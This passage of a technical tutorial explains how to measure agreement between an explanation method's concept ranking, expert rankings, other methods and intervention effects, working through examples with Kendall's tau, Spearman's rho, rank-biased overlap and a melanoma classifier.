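In a constructed example, a classifier scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. An explanation method ranks eight concepts by how strongly they influence the score, whether they raise or lower it. Three dermatologists rank the same concepts by how strongly each should count, and ordering the concepts by the sum of their three ranks gives the expert reference ranking.

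| Concept | Method | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Sum | Experts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink mark | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Irregular pigment network | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Asymmetry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Blue-white veil | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Ruler | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 | 7 |
| Regular network | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
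| Hair | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 | 8 |

An irregular pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines) and a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish patch) are signs of melanoma, while a regular network is evidence against it. A model might use ink marks, rulers and hair as shortcuts.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

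$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of concept $i$. From top to bottom, the squared differences between the method and the combined experts are 25, 1, 0, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 0. They sum to 36, so $\rho = 1-216/504 = 0.57$. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give 0 on average.

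Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of concepts. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs are reversed, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Eight concepts form 28 pairs, of which 21 agree and 7 are reversed, so $\tau = (21 - 7)/28 = 0.50$. "Ink mark" is in five of the reversed pairs. The other two are asymmetry with blue-white veil, and ruler with regular network.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses $\tau$ for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local reversals, and $\rho$ for overall trends. If four separate pairs of neighbours swap places in a ranking of eight concepts, $\tau$ is 0.71 and $\rho$ is 0.90. If one concept moves four places instead, $\tau$ is still 0.71 but $\rho$ drops to 0.76. This is because $\rho$ squares each concept's displacement, which makes one large displacement count for more than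 several small ones.

Both coefficients give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. This matters little with eight concepts but a great deal with thousands. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) screen concept lists that include the 20,000 most common English words. Nearly all pairs in such a list would consist of two irrelevant words, whose order is noise, so $\tau$ would mostly reflect that noise.

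### Comparing the top of the list

People usually read only the top of a ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who said they typically look at the top five to ten features. Of these, 21 considered the set of top features the most critical information. The simplest measure is therefore the top-$k$ overlap, the number of concepts that both top-$k$ lists contain, divided by $k$. In the example, the method's top three and the experts' top three share the irregular network and asymmetry, so the overlap is 2/3.

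*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Jaccard measure, which divides the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. The same two lists then score 2/4, so a report has to state which formula was used.

Overlap ignores order, and it is necessarily high when $k$ is close to $n$. On one dataset, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, where any two lists must share at least three, so the overlap is at least 0.6. Their stricter "rank agreement" counts only features in the same position in both lists, but one new feature at the top can shift the others down and reduce the score to zero. For example, the lists A, B, C, D and X, A, B, C share three of their four members but have none in the same position.

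Sign agreement also takes the direction of influence into account. It is the number of concepts that appear in both top-$k$ lists with the same sign, divided by $k$. If the method found that asymmetry lowers the melanoma score, while the dermatologists hold that it should raise the score, sign agreement would be 1/3. The overlap, $\rho$ and $\tau$ would not change, because they use only the strength of influence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two explanations that have a $\rho$ of 1.00 when ranked by magnitude, but a correlation of −0.83 between their signed scores.

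Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids the choice of a single $k$. It computes the overlap $A_d$ at every depth $d$ and averages the results with weights that shrink down the list:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. It is the probability that an imagined reader goes on to the next item, so this reader reads $1/(1-p)$ items on average. For complete lists of $n$ concepts, the sum stops at $n$ and the remaining weight, $p^n$, goes to the final overlap, which is 1.

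In the example, the overlaps from depth 1 to depth 8 are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 1 and 1. With $p=0.5$, RBO is 0.31. Reversing both lists, which puts the misplaced ink mark at the bottom, raises RBO to 0.81 but leaves $\rho$ and $\tau$ unchanged. RBO's weakness is that it depends on $p$. Hwang and colleagues set $p=1-1/n$, which is 0.875 here and corresponds to reading eight items on average. This raises RBO for the original lists from 0.31 to 0.74.

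If the experts only grade concepts as relevant or irrelevant, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which Lazard and colleagues use, is more suitable. Its common form divides each concept's grade by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, adds up the results for the top $k$ concepts and divides the sum by the best possible total. If the experts mark the irregular network, asymmetry, veil and streaks with 1 and everything else with 0, the method's top three concepts score 1.13 out of a possible 2.13, giving an nDCG of 0.53.

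### Ties and missing concepts

Expert lists often contain ties. *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* compared a model's feature ranking with the order of physicians' average ratings of clinical features. Three physicians rated the features on a five-point scale, which allows only 13 different averages, so a list of more than 13 features must contain ties.

For $\rho$, tied concepts share the average of the ranks they occupy. StatsRef's *rank correlation* gives the values 12, 5, 5, 3 and 1 as an example, which get the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. The analyst then has to use the full correlation formula, because the shortcut with squared differences no longer holds exactly. For $\tau$, tied pairs count neither as agreeing nor as reversed, and the version called $\tau_b$ also adjusts the denominator:

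$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-T_1)(n_0-T_2)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of all pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each list.

Suppose the dermatologists tied ink mark, ruler and hair for last place because none of them is evidence. Then $C$ falls to 18, $D$ stays at 7, and $\tau_b = 11/\sqrt{28\times 25} = 0.42$. The earlier value of 0.50 was higher because it counted as agreements three pairs of irrelevant concepts that the experts had been forced to order.

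Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that a tie can mean either that the items are equal or that their order is unknown. When the order is unknown and one list is the reference, they recommend averaging the score over all ways of breaking the ties. For $\tau$, this is the same as dividing by the number of all pairs, tied or not, which gives 11/28, or 0.39. Their b-variant, which corrects for ties as $\tau_b$ does, is meant for comparing two lists when neither is the reference.

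Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule can make two rankings seem to agree more than they do. Corsi and Urbano found that sorting tied search results by document number inflates rank-biased overlap (RBO), because the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Piratla and colleagues order concepts with equal scores alphabetically, which carries the same risk.

The two lists may also contain different concepts. The dermatologists might add "recent growth", which the method never tested, whereas other concepts may be missing from the method's list because it tested them and ranked them too low to show. $\rho$ and $\tau$ need the same concepts in both lists, so the analyst has to restrict them to the shared concepts and report the others separately. RBO can handle both cases, and it gives bounds when only the top of each list is known. From the top three alone, with $p=0.5$, the skin-lesion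 lists have an RBO between 0.26 and 0.33. The lower bound assumes that the unseen parts have nothing in common, and the upper bound assumes that they match as well as possible.

### Swaps between nearly equal scores

Ranks discard the distances between scores. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with two explanations of why a model classified "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive. One gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. The other gives "great" 0.80 and reverses the order of the six small scores. Both explanations identify "great" as the decisive word, but 15 of the 21 word pairs are reversed and $\tau$ is −0.43.

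Jukić and colleagues recommend the Pearson correlation between the scores, which is 0.99 here. They found that it was generally higher than $\tau$ on real data, and took this as a sign that $\tau$ penalized trivial swaps. But a higher value doesn't by itself show that Pearson is the better measure. In the toy example, one extreme word produces nearly all of the correlation, which would stay high whatever the order of the other six words.

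Comparing scores is also impractical when experts rank concepts, because they supply no scores. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from two explanation methods are hard to compare. Distances between scores can also understate disagreement. Hwang and colleagues found that they can be small even when the leading features change.

A better remedy is to keep the ranks, include the ties found by rerunning the method, and use $\tau_b$. In the film example, the six minor words would be tied with each other in both lists. Only the pairs that include "great" would count, and $\tau_b$ would be 1.

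### One large disagreement behind a moderate coefficient

The method and the dermatologists agree closely about the order of every concept except the ink mark. Without it, only 2 of the remaining 21 pairs are reversed, and $\tau$ rises from 0.50 to 0.81. Removing any other single concept leaves $\tau$ between 0.33 and 0.52. Audits for shortcuts are meant to find this kind of isolated disagreement, but a $\tau$ of 0.50 alone could also mean that the lists differ moderately throughout.

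The coefficient alone does not show this. A list that puts ink mark, ruler and hair last, as the experts do, but reverses seven of the ten pairs among the five clinical signs also has a $\tau$ of 0.50. The analyst should therefore list each concept's rank difference and recompute the coefficient with each concept left out in turn.

The 0.81 is useful for diagnosis, but the 0.50 should remain the main result because the analyst chose which concept to drop after seeing the disagreement. If the questionnaire had never asked the dermatologists about ink marks, the analyst could have obtained the same inflated figure without realizing it was inflated.

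### How much agreement to expect by chance

A permutation test shuffles one of the lists many times and counts how often the shuffled list agrees with the other list at least as well as the original did. For eight concepts, a computer can check all 40,320 orders. Of these, 2,191 (5.4%) have seven or fewer reversed pairs. Counting equally strong disagreement as well gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11 for $\tau$. For $\rho$ it is about 0.15.

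Neither coefficient is clearly distinguishable from chance. Eight concepts are too few to detect moderate agreement, so this doesn't show that the lists are unrelated. With eight concepts, $\tau$ would have to reach 0.64 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 20 concepts, a $\tau$ of 0.50 would have a p-value of about 0.002.

Some measures are well above zero even for shuffled lists:

| Measure | Method and experts | Average for shuffled lists |
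|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | 0.57 | 0 |
| $\tau$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RBO, $p=0.875$ | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The RBO of 0.74 is only 0.08 above chance, although it looks like the best result in the table. The top-3 overlap is no more convincing, since 29% of shuffled lists share at least two of the top three concepts.

Beating a random shuffle is a weak test for two lists that ought to be similar, so Hwang and colleagues also use the Mallows model, which generates noisy copies of a shared order. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability of a copy by a factor $q$ below 1. With $q=0.5$ and eight concepts, a copy has 5.3 reversed pairs on average, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.62. The analyst has to choose $q$, so it is best to show results for several values.

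### A trivial ranking as a baseline

A ranking can also agree with experts for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, experts and an explanation method may both rank common concepts high. To check this, the analyst can rank the concepts by frequency in the data and compare that list with the experts' ranking.

Suppose the order from most to least common is asymmetry, irregular pigment network, regular network, irregular streaks, hair, blue-white veil, ruler, ink mark. This order reverses nine pairs relative to the experts' ranking, so $\tau$ is 0.36. The method's ranking, with a $\tau$ of 0.50, reverses only two fewer pairs, even though the frequency order contains no information about the classifier.

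If the comparison involves further steps, the baseline should go through them too, so that it includes any agreement those steps produce by themselves. Lazard and colleagues drew as many random concepts as their method used, gave them random weights between 0.1 and 1, and passed them through the same templates, language-model judge and ranking procedure as the real explanations.

### How well the experts agree with each other

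A method is unlikely to agree with experts more than they agree with one another. In the example, Expert A's average $\tau$ with the other two is 0.75, Expert B's is 0.64 and Expert C's is 0.61. The method's average $\tau$ with the three experts is 0.38, clearly lower than all of these.

The method's 0.50 is not comparable with the agreement between individual experts, because it was measured against the combined ranking, where the experts' individual differences partly cancel out. Experts B and C also have a $\tau$ of 0.50 with each other, so comparing the two figures would wrongly make the method look as good as a dermatologist.

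Kendall's $W$ summarises the agreement among $m$ experts. If $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks for concept $i$ and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)-mT}$$

The term $T$ corrects for ties. It is the sum of $t^3-t$ over every group of $t$ tied concepts in every expert's list, and is zero here. The rank sums in the example range from 4 to 23 with a mean of 13.5, and their squared deviations from that mean add up to 334, so $W = 12\times 334/(9\times 504) = 0.88$.

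$W$ is 1 when all experts give the same order, but unrelated rankings don't give 0. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, sets out its relation to the mean $\rho$ over all pairs of experts, $\bar\rho$:

$$W=\frac{(m-1)\bar\rho+1}{m}$$

If $\bar\rho$ is zero, $W$ is $1/m$, which is 0.33 for three experts and 0.50 for two. The $W$ of 0.88 in the example corresponds to a $\bar\rho$ of 0.83.

To test $W$, the analyst shuffles each expert's ranks independently, recomputes $W$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of all values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. Legendre's simulations showed that the classical chi-square test is too conservative when there are few judges, so the permutation test is better for a small panel.

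$W$ can be significant even when one judge may not agree with the others. Legendre treated four mite species as judges, each ranking ten sites by its abundance there. $W$ was 0.44 with a p-value of 0.045, but one species had a mean $\rho$ of −0.17 with the other three. Shuffling only one judge's ranks tests whether that judge agrees with the rest, and for this species the p-value was 0.71. The software documented in vegan's *Kendall coefficient of concordance* reports these individual tests and each judge's mean $\rho$ with the others.

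Experts sometimes hardly agree with one another. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of explanations on three criteria. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.04, 0.18 and −0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was low partly because the clinicians differed in how readily they called a tie. On the first criterion, when neither of two raters called a tie, they preferred the same explanation in 68% of comparisons. When experts disagree this much, a method's low agreement with any one of them is weak evidence against it.

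### What to report

The report needs an interval for $\tau$ as well as its value. To estimate the interval, the analyst repeats the comparison, each time taking the ranking from one rerun of the method, drawing a new panel from the experts with replacement, combining the panel's ranks and recomputing $\tau$. The concepts stay fixed because the question is about this particular list.

In the example, redrawing the experts alone gives values from 0.29 to 0.50, with $\tau_b$ where ties arise. The original value is at the upper end because a redrawn panel often contains the same expert twice, so individual quirks cancel out less. Three experts are too few for a dependable interval, and reruns of the method could widen it. A full report of the comparison would contain:

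- **Coefficient:** $\tau = 0.50$ over eight concepts, with 7 of 28 pairs reversed.
- **Interval:** 0.29 to 0.50 from redrawing three experts, not counting variation between reruns of the method.
- **Yardsticks:** a permutation p-value of 0.11, and a $\tau$ of 0.36 for the frequency ranking. The method's average $\tau$ with individual experts is 0.38, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the experts among themselves ($W = 0.88$).
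- **Largest disagreements:** ink mark (first for the method, sixth for the experts), blue-white veil (fourth and second) and regular network (seventh and fifth).

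## Comparing the ranking with other explanation methods

A second explanation method gives the analyst another ranking of the same concepts without an expert panel. If the two rankings differ, either the methods measure different things or at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two methods can agree by making the same mistake. Toker and colleagues note that most earlier evaluations of explanations relied on indirect evidence, such as whether different methods agreed.

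### Choosing the second method

Both methods should explain the same output of the same model, on the same inputs and with the same list of concepts. The output is easy to overlook, but a ranking for "beagle" is a poor check on a ranking for "beagle rather than foxhound". *Contrastive Concept Importance* warns that scores for a single class may miss concepts tied to the classifier's uncertainty. If both methods work inside the network, they should also use the same layer. *GCAV* (2025) reports one layer of GoogLeNet in which every concept tested had a high TCAV score for "zebra".

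The methods should differ in how they recognise the concepts and how they calculate importance. For a TCAV ranking of the zebra class, the options include:

| Second method | What it shares with the first | What agreement helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV with another way of fitting the CAV | concept pictures, zebra photographs, gradient | a fault in fitting the CAV |
| TCAV with new concept pictures | zebra photographs, gradient | an accident of the first pictures |
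| Regression of the zebra score on human concept labels | zebra photographs | a fault in the CAVs or the gradient |

The regression shares the least with TCAV, but it measures association rather than the sensitivity that TCAV measures. The analyst often has to choose between a method that shares little with TCAV and one that measures the same property.

### How two correct methods can disagree

Suppose a classifier computes its zebra score from four concepts:

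$$8\,\min(1,\ \text{stripes}+\text{mane})+\text{grass}+5\,\text{tail}$$

One photograph contains stripes and mane in the amount of 1 each, grass in the amount of 3 and tail in the amount of 0.2. Its score is 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. Three common scores give these results:

| Concept | Local sensitivity | Total contribution | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mane | 0 | 4 | 0 |
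| Grass | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tail | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Local sensitivity is the derivative, as in TCAV. It is zero for stripes and mane because either is enough to bring the first term to its maximum. For the same reason, removing one of them doesn't change the score, although removing both would lower it by 8. The total contribution here is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a concept adds to the score over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Stripes add 8 if they come before the mane and 0 if they come after it, so their average is 4.

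Each column has a different concept or pair of concepts at the top. Sensitivity and total contribution give opposite orders ($\tau_b = -1$), although both describe the classifier correctly.

Scores based on association can differ in a similar way. *ICON decomposition* compares a marginal score with a Shapley version. When two concepts are correlated, the marginal score credits each with all the variance they share, while the Shapley version divides this variance between them. The paper also rescales the scores of all methods to the same total, which makes them easier to plot side by side, but they still measure different things.

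### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. These methods ranked input features, such as words or table columns, rather than concepts.

The team then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one).

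For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. Results for photographs depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image segments, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

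On the defendants' data, the gradient methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly. Fel and colleagues show algebraically that when the output is a weighted sum, the first two methods both reduce to the weight and the other two to the weight times the amount present. Much of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because the first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

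Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 68% of the responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants explained why they would rely on one over the other, 33% of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% were based on intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

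Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements in it. Seven of these 14 resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% for people who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore represents 12 of the 14.

An analyst has to compare explanation methods on the model in question, because which methods disagree most can vary from one model to another. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the random starting weights. For each network, they ordered ten pairs of methods by how much the two methods disagreed. No pair disagreed strongly across all datasets and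 measures, and the order could change considerably between networks that performed almost equally well.

### Recent comparisons of concept methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 found some close agreement between concept methods, mainly between similar ones. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual linear classifier behind a CAV with a faster calculation. In GoogLeNet, TCAV led to similar conclusions with either version, and both ranked "polka dotted" first in the earlier layers of one example. This is good evidence that the faster calculation can replace the slower one, but weak evidence that the ranking is faithful, because the rest of TCAV is the same in both versions. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that seemingly different ways of computing CAVs are equivalent when the two sets of pictures are the same size and, for one of the methods, the regularisation is strong.

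Even two implementations of TCAV can produce different rankings. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied their own implementation and Captum's to the same classifiers. The mean rank correlation between the results was only 0.41, and 95.8% of Captum's scores were exactly 0 or 1, which left many ties in its rankings.

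They also trained 16 control classifiers, each to detect one of four clinical concepts. They matched the training images on the other concepts, so they knew which concept should rank first. In the table, the regression predicts a classifier's output from concept scores, and the image-editing test changes a concept in generated images. The last column gives the mean rank correlation between classifiers that differ only in their random seed.

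| Method | Controls passed | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Image-editing test | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum's version | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |

If TCAV and the regression had disagreed about one of these controls, the regression would have been more reliable, but this may not hold for ordinary classifiers. Correlations between concepts mislead a regression, and matching weakens them, so Rahman and colleagues caution that these controls cannot reveal the regression's main weakness.

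### U-ACE and its reference ranking

Piratla and colleagues compared four concept methods with a reference ranking. Their own method, U-ACE, shrinks the scores of noisily measured concepts. Two others, O-CBM and Y-CBM, adapt techniques for building concept bottleneck models. These three methods recognise concepts from their names, using a model trained on images and text, and then fit a weighted sum of the concepts to the classifier's output. The fourth, TCAV, learns each concept from labelled examples.

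The reference, which they call the Oracle, also fits a weighted sum but uses human labels for the concepts. It is a lasso regression, which sets many small weights to zero. The team explained a scene classifier with about 730 concepts and measured each method's Kendall distance from the reference, the share of concept pairs in reversed order. They counted only concepts to which the reference gave some weight, and averaged over 20 scenes:

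| Method | Distance with ADE20k | Distance with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| U-ACE | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| TCAV | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| O-CBM | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Y-CBM | 0.48 | 0.52 |

A random order would have a distance of about 0.5, so O-CBM and Y-CBM did either barely better or slightly worse than chance. Without ties, $\tau$ is one minus twice the distance, so even U-ACE's results correspond to a $\tau$ of only 0.32 and 0.36. In a separate test on bird photographs, TCAV came closer to the reference than U-ACE at every list length, but it had an advantage because it learned from human concept labels, as the reference did.

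The reference shows the weighted sum we would get if we knew which concepts were in each picture, so it helps find errors caused by poor concept recognition. But it describes associations between labels and outputs, which may differ from what the classifier uses. For "runway", its leading concepts included "plane", "field" and "sky". The classifier may respond to the sky, or the sky may simply appear in most pictures of runways.

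The reference ranking also changed with the probe set. When the probe set changed from ADE20k to Pascal, the concepts with some weight moved by an average of 41% of the length of the list. The classifier was the same, so at least one of the two reference rankings must be a poor guide to its general behaviour. U-ACE's rankings moved by 19%. TCAV measures sensitivity, so its ranking could also be far from the reference without being wrong.

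### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

The argument for relying on agreement is that two independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each method puts the right concept first 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of ten wrong concepts at random. They agree on the right concept in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 0.9%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time.

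This depends on the errors being independent. If both methods always make the same errors, the figure stays at 70%. If two thirds of each method's errors come from a shared source that leads both to the same wrong concept, the figure rises only to about 75%. Nobody knows these proportions for a real pair of methods, but there are clear examples of shared errors.

Piratla and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish red and green images from blue and white ones, so red and green should be equally important to the first class. Most methods gave "red" the wrong importance when the probe set contained no red images, and "green" the wrong importance when it contained no green images. If the methods had been compared on only one of these probe sets, the error most of them shared could have been mistaken for a finding.

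Rahman and colleagues tried to train a classifier to detect a blue-white veil, using labels from another model that were close to zero for almost every image. As a result, the training images with high and low veil labels differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label but by 1.22 in the label for vascular structures. Their version of TCAV still passed this control, ranking "veil" as the top concept. They call the pass circular because the concept pictures and the classifier's training labels came from the same faulty source.

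In the zebra example, the plain gradient is zero for stripes and mane. SmoothGrad, which uses the same gradient, would also give zero unless the noise was large enough to bring the first term below its maximum. Their agreement would not show what happens when both concepts disappear. Fel and colleagues show algebraically that in the layer just before the output, deletion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients must produce the same order.

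Despite these cases, agreement still carries some weight if the methods fail in different ways. Rahman and colleagues used this reasoning to check their image-editing test, which had relied on the same labels as its controls. They used labels from a second model to build 12 new controls for three of the concepts, and the test again found the right concept in all 12. The two sets of controls had different leftover imbalances, so a single labelling error is less likely to explain both results. The support is limited because the second model was trained on the same dermatology images as the first. The fourth concept had too few matched images to repeat the test.

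### Resolving a conflict

Suppose TCAV ranks "ink mark" first for a melanoma classifier, while a regression on concept labels ranks it sixth. The analyst can proceed in three steps:

1. **Align the questions.** Check that both rankings concern the same output, inputs, layer and direction of influence, then compare what the scores measure. If only 2% of the images contain ink, the classifier may be very sensitive to it even though ink contributes little on average. Both rankings would then be correct, and the report should say which question each of them answers.
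2. **Check the stability of both rankings.** Rerun both methods and see whether the rank intervals for "ink mark" overlap. Methods that sample altered inputs also need enough samples. Müller and colleagues found that Captum's defaults for KernelSHAP and LIME, 25 and 50 samples, were too low for many of their models.
3. **Intervene on the disputed concepts.** Add ink to some images, remove it from others and record how the output changes. Concepts that may stand in for each other, such as ink marks and rulers, also need changing together, because removing only one may have no effect.

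A faithfulness metric is not a reliable substitute for the third step, because different metrics can give different winners. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that three established metrics for feature explanations can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these metrics conflict in the zebra example. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the chosen concept remains, so a smaller loss is better. The loss is 4 for stripes and 9 for grass, so stripes are the better explanation by this metric. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the chosen concept is removed, so a larger loss is better. The loss is 0 for stripes and 3 for grass, so grass is better by this metric.

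Averaging the two rankings would put "ink mark" somewhere in the middle of the list, where a reader might overlook a possible shortcut. If nobody can change the disputed concept in a realistic way, the report should show both rankings and mark that concept's position as unresolved.

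## Testing the ranking by changing the concepts

The most direct way to check a concept ranking is to measure intervention effects, meaning how much the output changes when one concept changes and everything else stays the same. If "ink mark" ranks above "asymmetry" for a melanoma classifier, changing the ink mark should affect the output more than changing the asymmetry.

Suppose an analyst edits a set of skin images and records the average change in the predicted probability of melanoma:

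| Concept | Rank in the list | Intervention effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ink mark | 1 | 0.20 |
| Irregular pigment network | 2 | 0.12 |
| Asymmetry | 3 | 0.15 |
| Hair | 4 | 0.01 |

The list has five of the six pairs in the right order. Toker and colleagues call this kind of agreement order-faithfulness, and here it is 5/6, or 0.83. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is twice that figure minus one, or 0.67. Toker and colleagues estimate each effect from pairs of original and altered texts. They also report how far the predicted effects are from the measured ones, because an explanation can get the order right and the sizes badly wrong.

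The change made to a concept has to suit the importance score being tested. TCAV measures sensitivity to a small addition of a concept, so removing the whole concept is a poor test of a TCAV score. The changes also have to be of comparable size, but an ink dot and a more ragged border have no common unit. One solution is to increase each concept from absent to the amount typical of images that contain it. The analyst should also look at the change in output for each image, since an edit that raises half of the outputs and lowers the other half can have an average effect of zero.

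### Editing the inputs

Editing an input tests the whole model and needs no access to its internals. It is easy for concepts that a few lines of code can draw, such as ink dots or rulers, but making a border more irregular takes a skilled person or an image generator.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one such generator. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise from it step by step. In this one, the network that removes the noise has a layer of named concepts, so a user can switch "smile" from 0 to 1 and the model redraws the face. An extra term in the calculation keeps the result close to the original picture.

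Such an editor can change other things by accident. If it removes ink and also lightens the lesion slightly, the output may fall because of the lighter lesion. *CASL* (2026) proposes an Editing Precision Ratio, which compares the change in the intended attribute with the changes in other attributes, as measured by separate classifiers. A good ratio is reassuring, but an accidental change could still have affected the output. The classifiers only cover attributes somebody thought to list, and the model under test may react more strongly to a small accidental change than to a large intended one.

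Edited images can also look unnatural. A pasted dot has sharper edges than real ink, and the model may respond to the edges. To check for this, the analyst can make a placebo edit, using the same tool on the same area to add something irrelevant, such as a skin-coloured dot. If the purple dot raises the melanoma probability by 0.20 and the skin-coloured one raises it by 0.15, most of the effect comes from the pasting.

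*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) instead edits a concept out of the pictures of a class and measures how much the concept's importance score changes. The average change was 0.031 when real photographs defined the concept, and between 0.013 and 0.016 when generated pictures did. The standard deviations were about twice these averages or more, so the change varied greatly from case to case. This procedure tests whether the score responds to the concept's removal, but testing whether the model responds requires checking its output.

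### Removing a direction from the activations

An analyst with access to the model's activations can leave the image alone and remove the concept's direction. If $a$ is the activation and $v$ is a CAV of length one, the new activation is

$$a' = a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

The rest of the network then computes the output from $a'$. This takes a fraction of a second and works for concepts that nobody can edit in a picture. *Contrastive Concept Importance* uses this method for several directions at once. For concepts that come from a factorisation of the activations, it uses a second method, which changes a concept's coefficient and rebuilds the activation from all the coefficients. Rebuilding is never exact and can change the output by itself, so the analyst should compare the result with the output from the activation rebuilt with all its concepts in place.

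The main danger is that a direction represents more than the named concept. In an earlier example, the CAV labelled "red" was 0.6 times a pure red direction plus 0.8 times a pure triangle direction, and the model used only the triangle. Suppose a picture of a blue triangle has an activation of one unit of pure triangle, which contributes 0.5 points to the class score. Removing "red" leaves 0.36 units of triangle and −0.48 units of red, so the class score falls from 0.50 to 0.18, although the picture contains no red and the model doesn't use colour. The intervention appears to confirm the high rank of "red" because it relies on the same faulty CAV as the ranking. Recolouring a red triangle would have revealed the error, because the class score would have stayed the same.

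Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, even though these models let the user set a named concept directly. They generated pictures of two types of robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", using a known rule that determined a robot's type from its body parts. They trained a "label-free" bottleneck model, a type designed to work without human labels, on concept labels supplied by another model. It classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Replacing all its concept predictions with the true values reduced this to 53.6%.

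To find out why, they rounded each of the model's concept predictions to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though no concept switched between present and absent. The model had been using extra information in the decimals, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 for a concept it predicted to be present. Researchers call this leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets. Anyone who measures intervention effects in a bottleneck model should therefore round all the concepts and record the output before switching one of them.

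### Deletion and insertion curves

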